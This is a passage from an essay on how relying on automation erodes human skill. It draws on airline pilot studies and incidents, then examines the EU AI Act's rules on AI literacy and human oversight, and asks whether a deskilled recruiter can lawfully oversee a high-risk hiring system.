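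Manual control does fade somewhat. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience. The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still have most of the skill. Neither study followed the same pilots over time, so neither can show how much skill any individual had lost.

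Regulators have responded by encouraging practice. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that manual handling errors had increased, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Three passengers died that July when an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly in clear weather and hit a seawall. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the airline's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on ordinary flights. The crew had also misunderstood what the automatic throttle was doing, so more manual practice might not have been enough to prevent the crash.

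Encouraging people to practise a skill does not ensure that they do. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. An office that tells staff to "stay sharp" but keeps no record of the work they do without AI would also struggle to tell how often they practise.

The comparison with office work has limits. Airlines can rehearse rare failures in realistic simulators, and pilots must pass regular checks to keep flying. Few office workers have anything similar, although an accounts department could make a simple simulator from last year's invoices. An autopilot usually sounds an alarm when it disconnects, while a language model can write a false reference without warning. Aircraft also change slowly, whereas an office may get a new model every few months, so staff have less time to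 learn how it fails. But an accountant who discovers a problem can usually take a day to think about it.

Office workers may have more to lose in one respect, because nearly all of their skill is mental, the kind that the 747 pilots had trouble with. Reviewing a contract, for example, has no manual side. The study's result about mind-wandering is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people who stay mentally involved while supervising automation may keep more of their skill. The study cannot establish this, since the better pilots may have found it easier to pay attention.

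### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants. An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably fall outside that category. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems and weakened its duty to train staff.

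| Provision | Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and users of AI at work must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | In force in this form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Article 26(2) | Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them | Same dates as Article 14 |

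Even after those dates, the rules will generally not apply to a high-risk system already in use until its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output too much. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for the police and border control.

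Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, because a recruiter who knows about the bias may still accept the system's shortlist when she has 300 applications to get through by Friday. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add an on-screen warning but has no control over the deadline an employer sets. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, but most of those standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

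Article 4 already applies, but it requires little. It used to require organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must only "take measures to support" it, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Even under the old wording, the European Commission advised that employers did not have to measure their staff's knowledge of AI.

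AI literacy also differs from skill in the work itself. The legal definition, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, covers the knowledge people need to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A course on how language models invent references would count towards AI literacy, but practice in recognising an implausible reference would probably count as professional training. An employer could therefore comply with Article 4 while its staff lost skills they need for their work.

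Critics disagree about whether the EU AI Act asks for too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates and that the amendments bought time but were mostly cosmetic. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Both could be right, since a rule can be expensive to follow and still achieve little if the person overseeing the AI cannot judge its output.

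### Can someone who has lost the skill be a lawful overseer?

Suppose an employer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants and assigns a recruiter to oversee it. She has taken a course on automation bias and has full authority to overrule the ranking. But she has not assessed an application on her own for five years, and can no longer tell a strong candidate from a weak one without the system's score.

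According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The recruiter has the authority and the training but, on the most natural reading, lacks the competence. Article 14 describes the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and someone who cannot recognise an unfair ranking can do little to prevent it. The word "have" also suggests that overseers must remain competent after they are appointed.

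An employer could argue that "necessary" competence means only the ability to operate the system, follow its instructions and report anything odd. This reading is weaker, but it may be hard to disprove in practice. The two articles do not require testing how well overseers work without the system, and a training certificate is much easier to show an inspector than a skill. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the rule does not apply yet.

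Under Article 14, an overseer must also be able to disregard the system's output in any particular case. If the recruiter does so, somebody has to rank the applicants without it. If nobody in the firm can do that, she will be under great pressure to accept the system's ranking and will have little practical power to override it.

To be sure of meeting the competence requirement, an employer could test its overseers each year by having them assess old applications without the system, and keep the results. It would have to protect those records from misuse. An AI system that monitored how attentively the overseers worked might itself count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance and behaviour.
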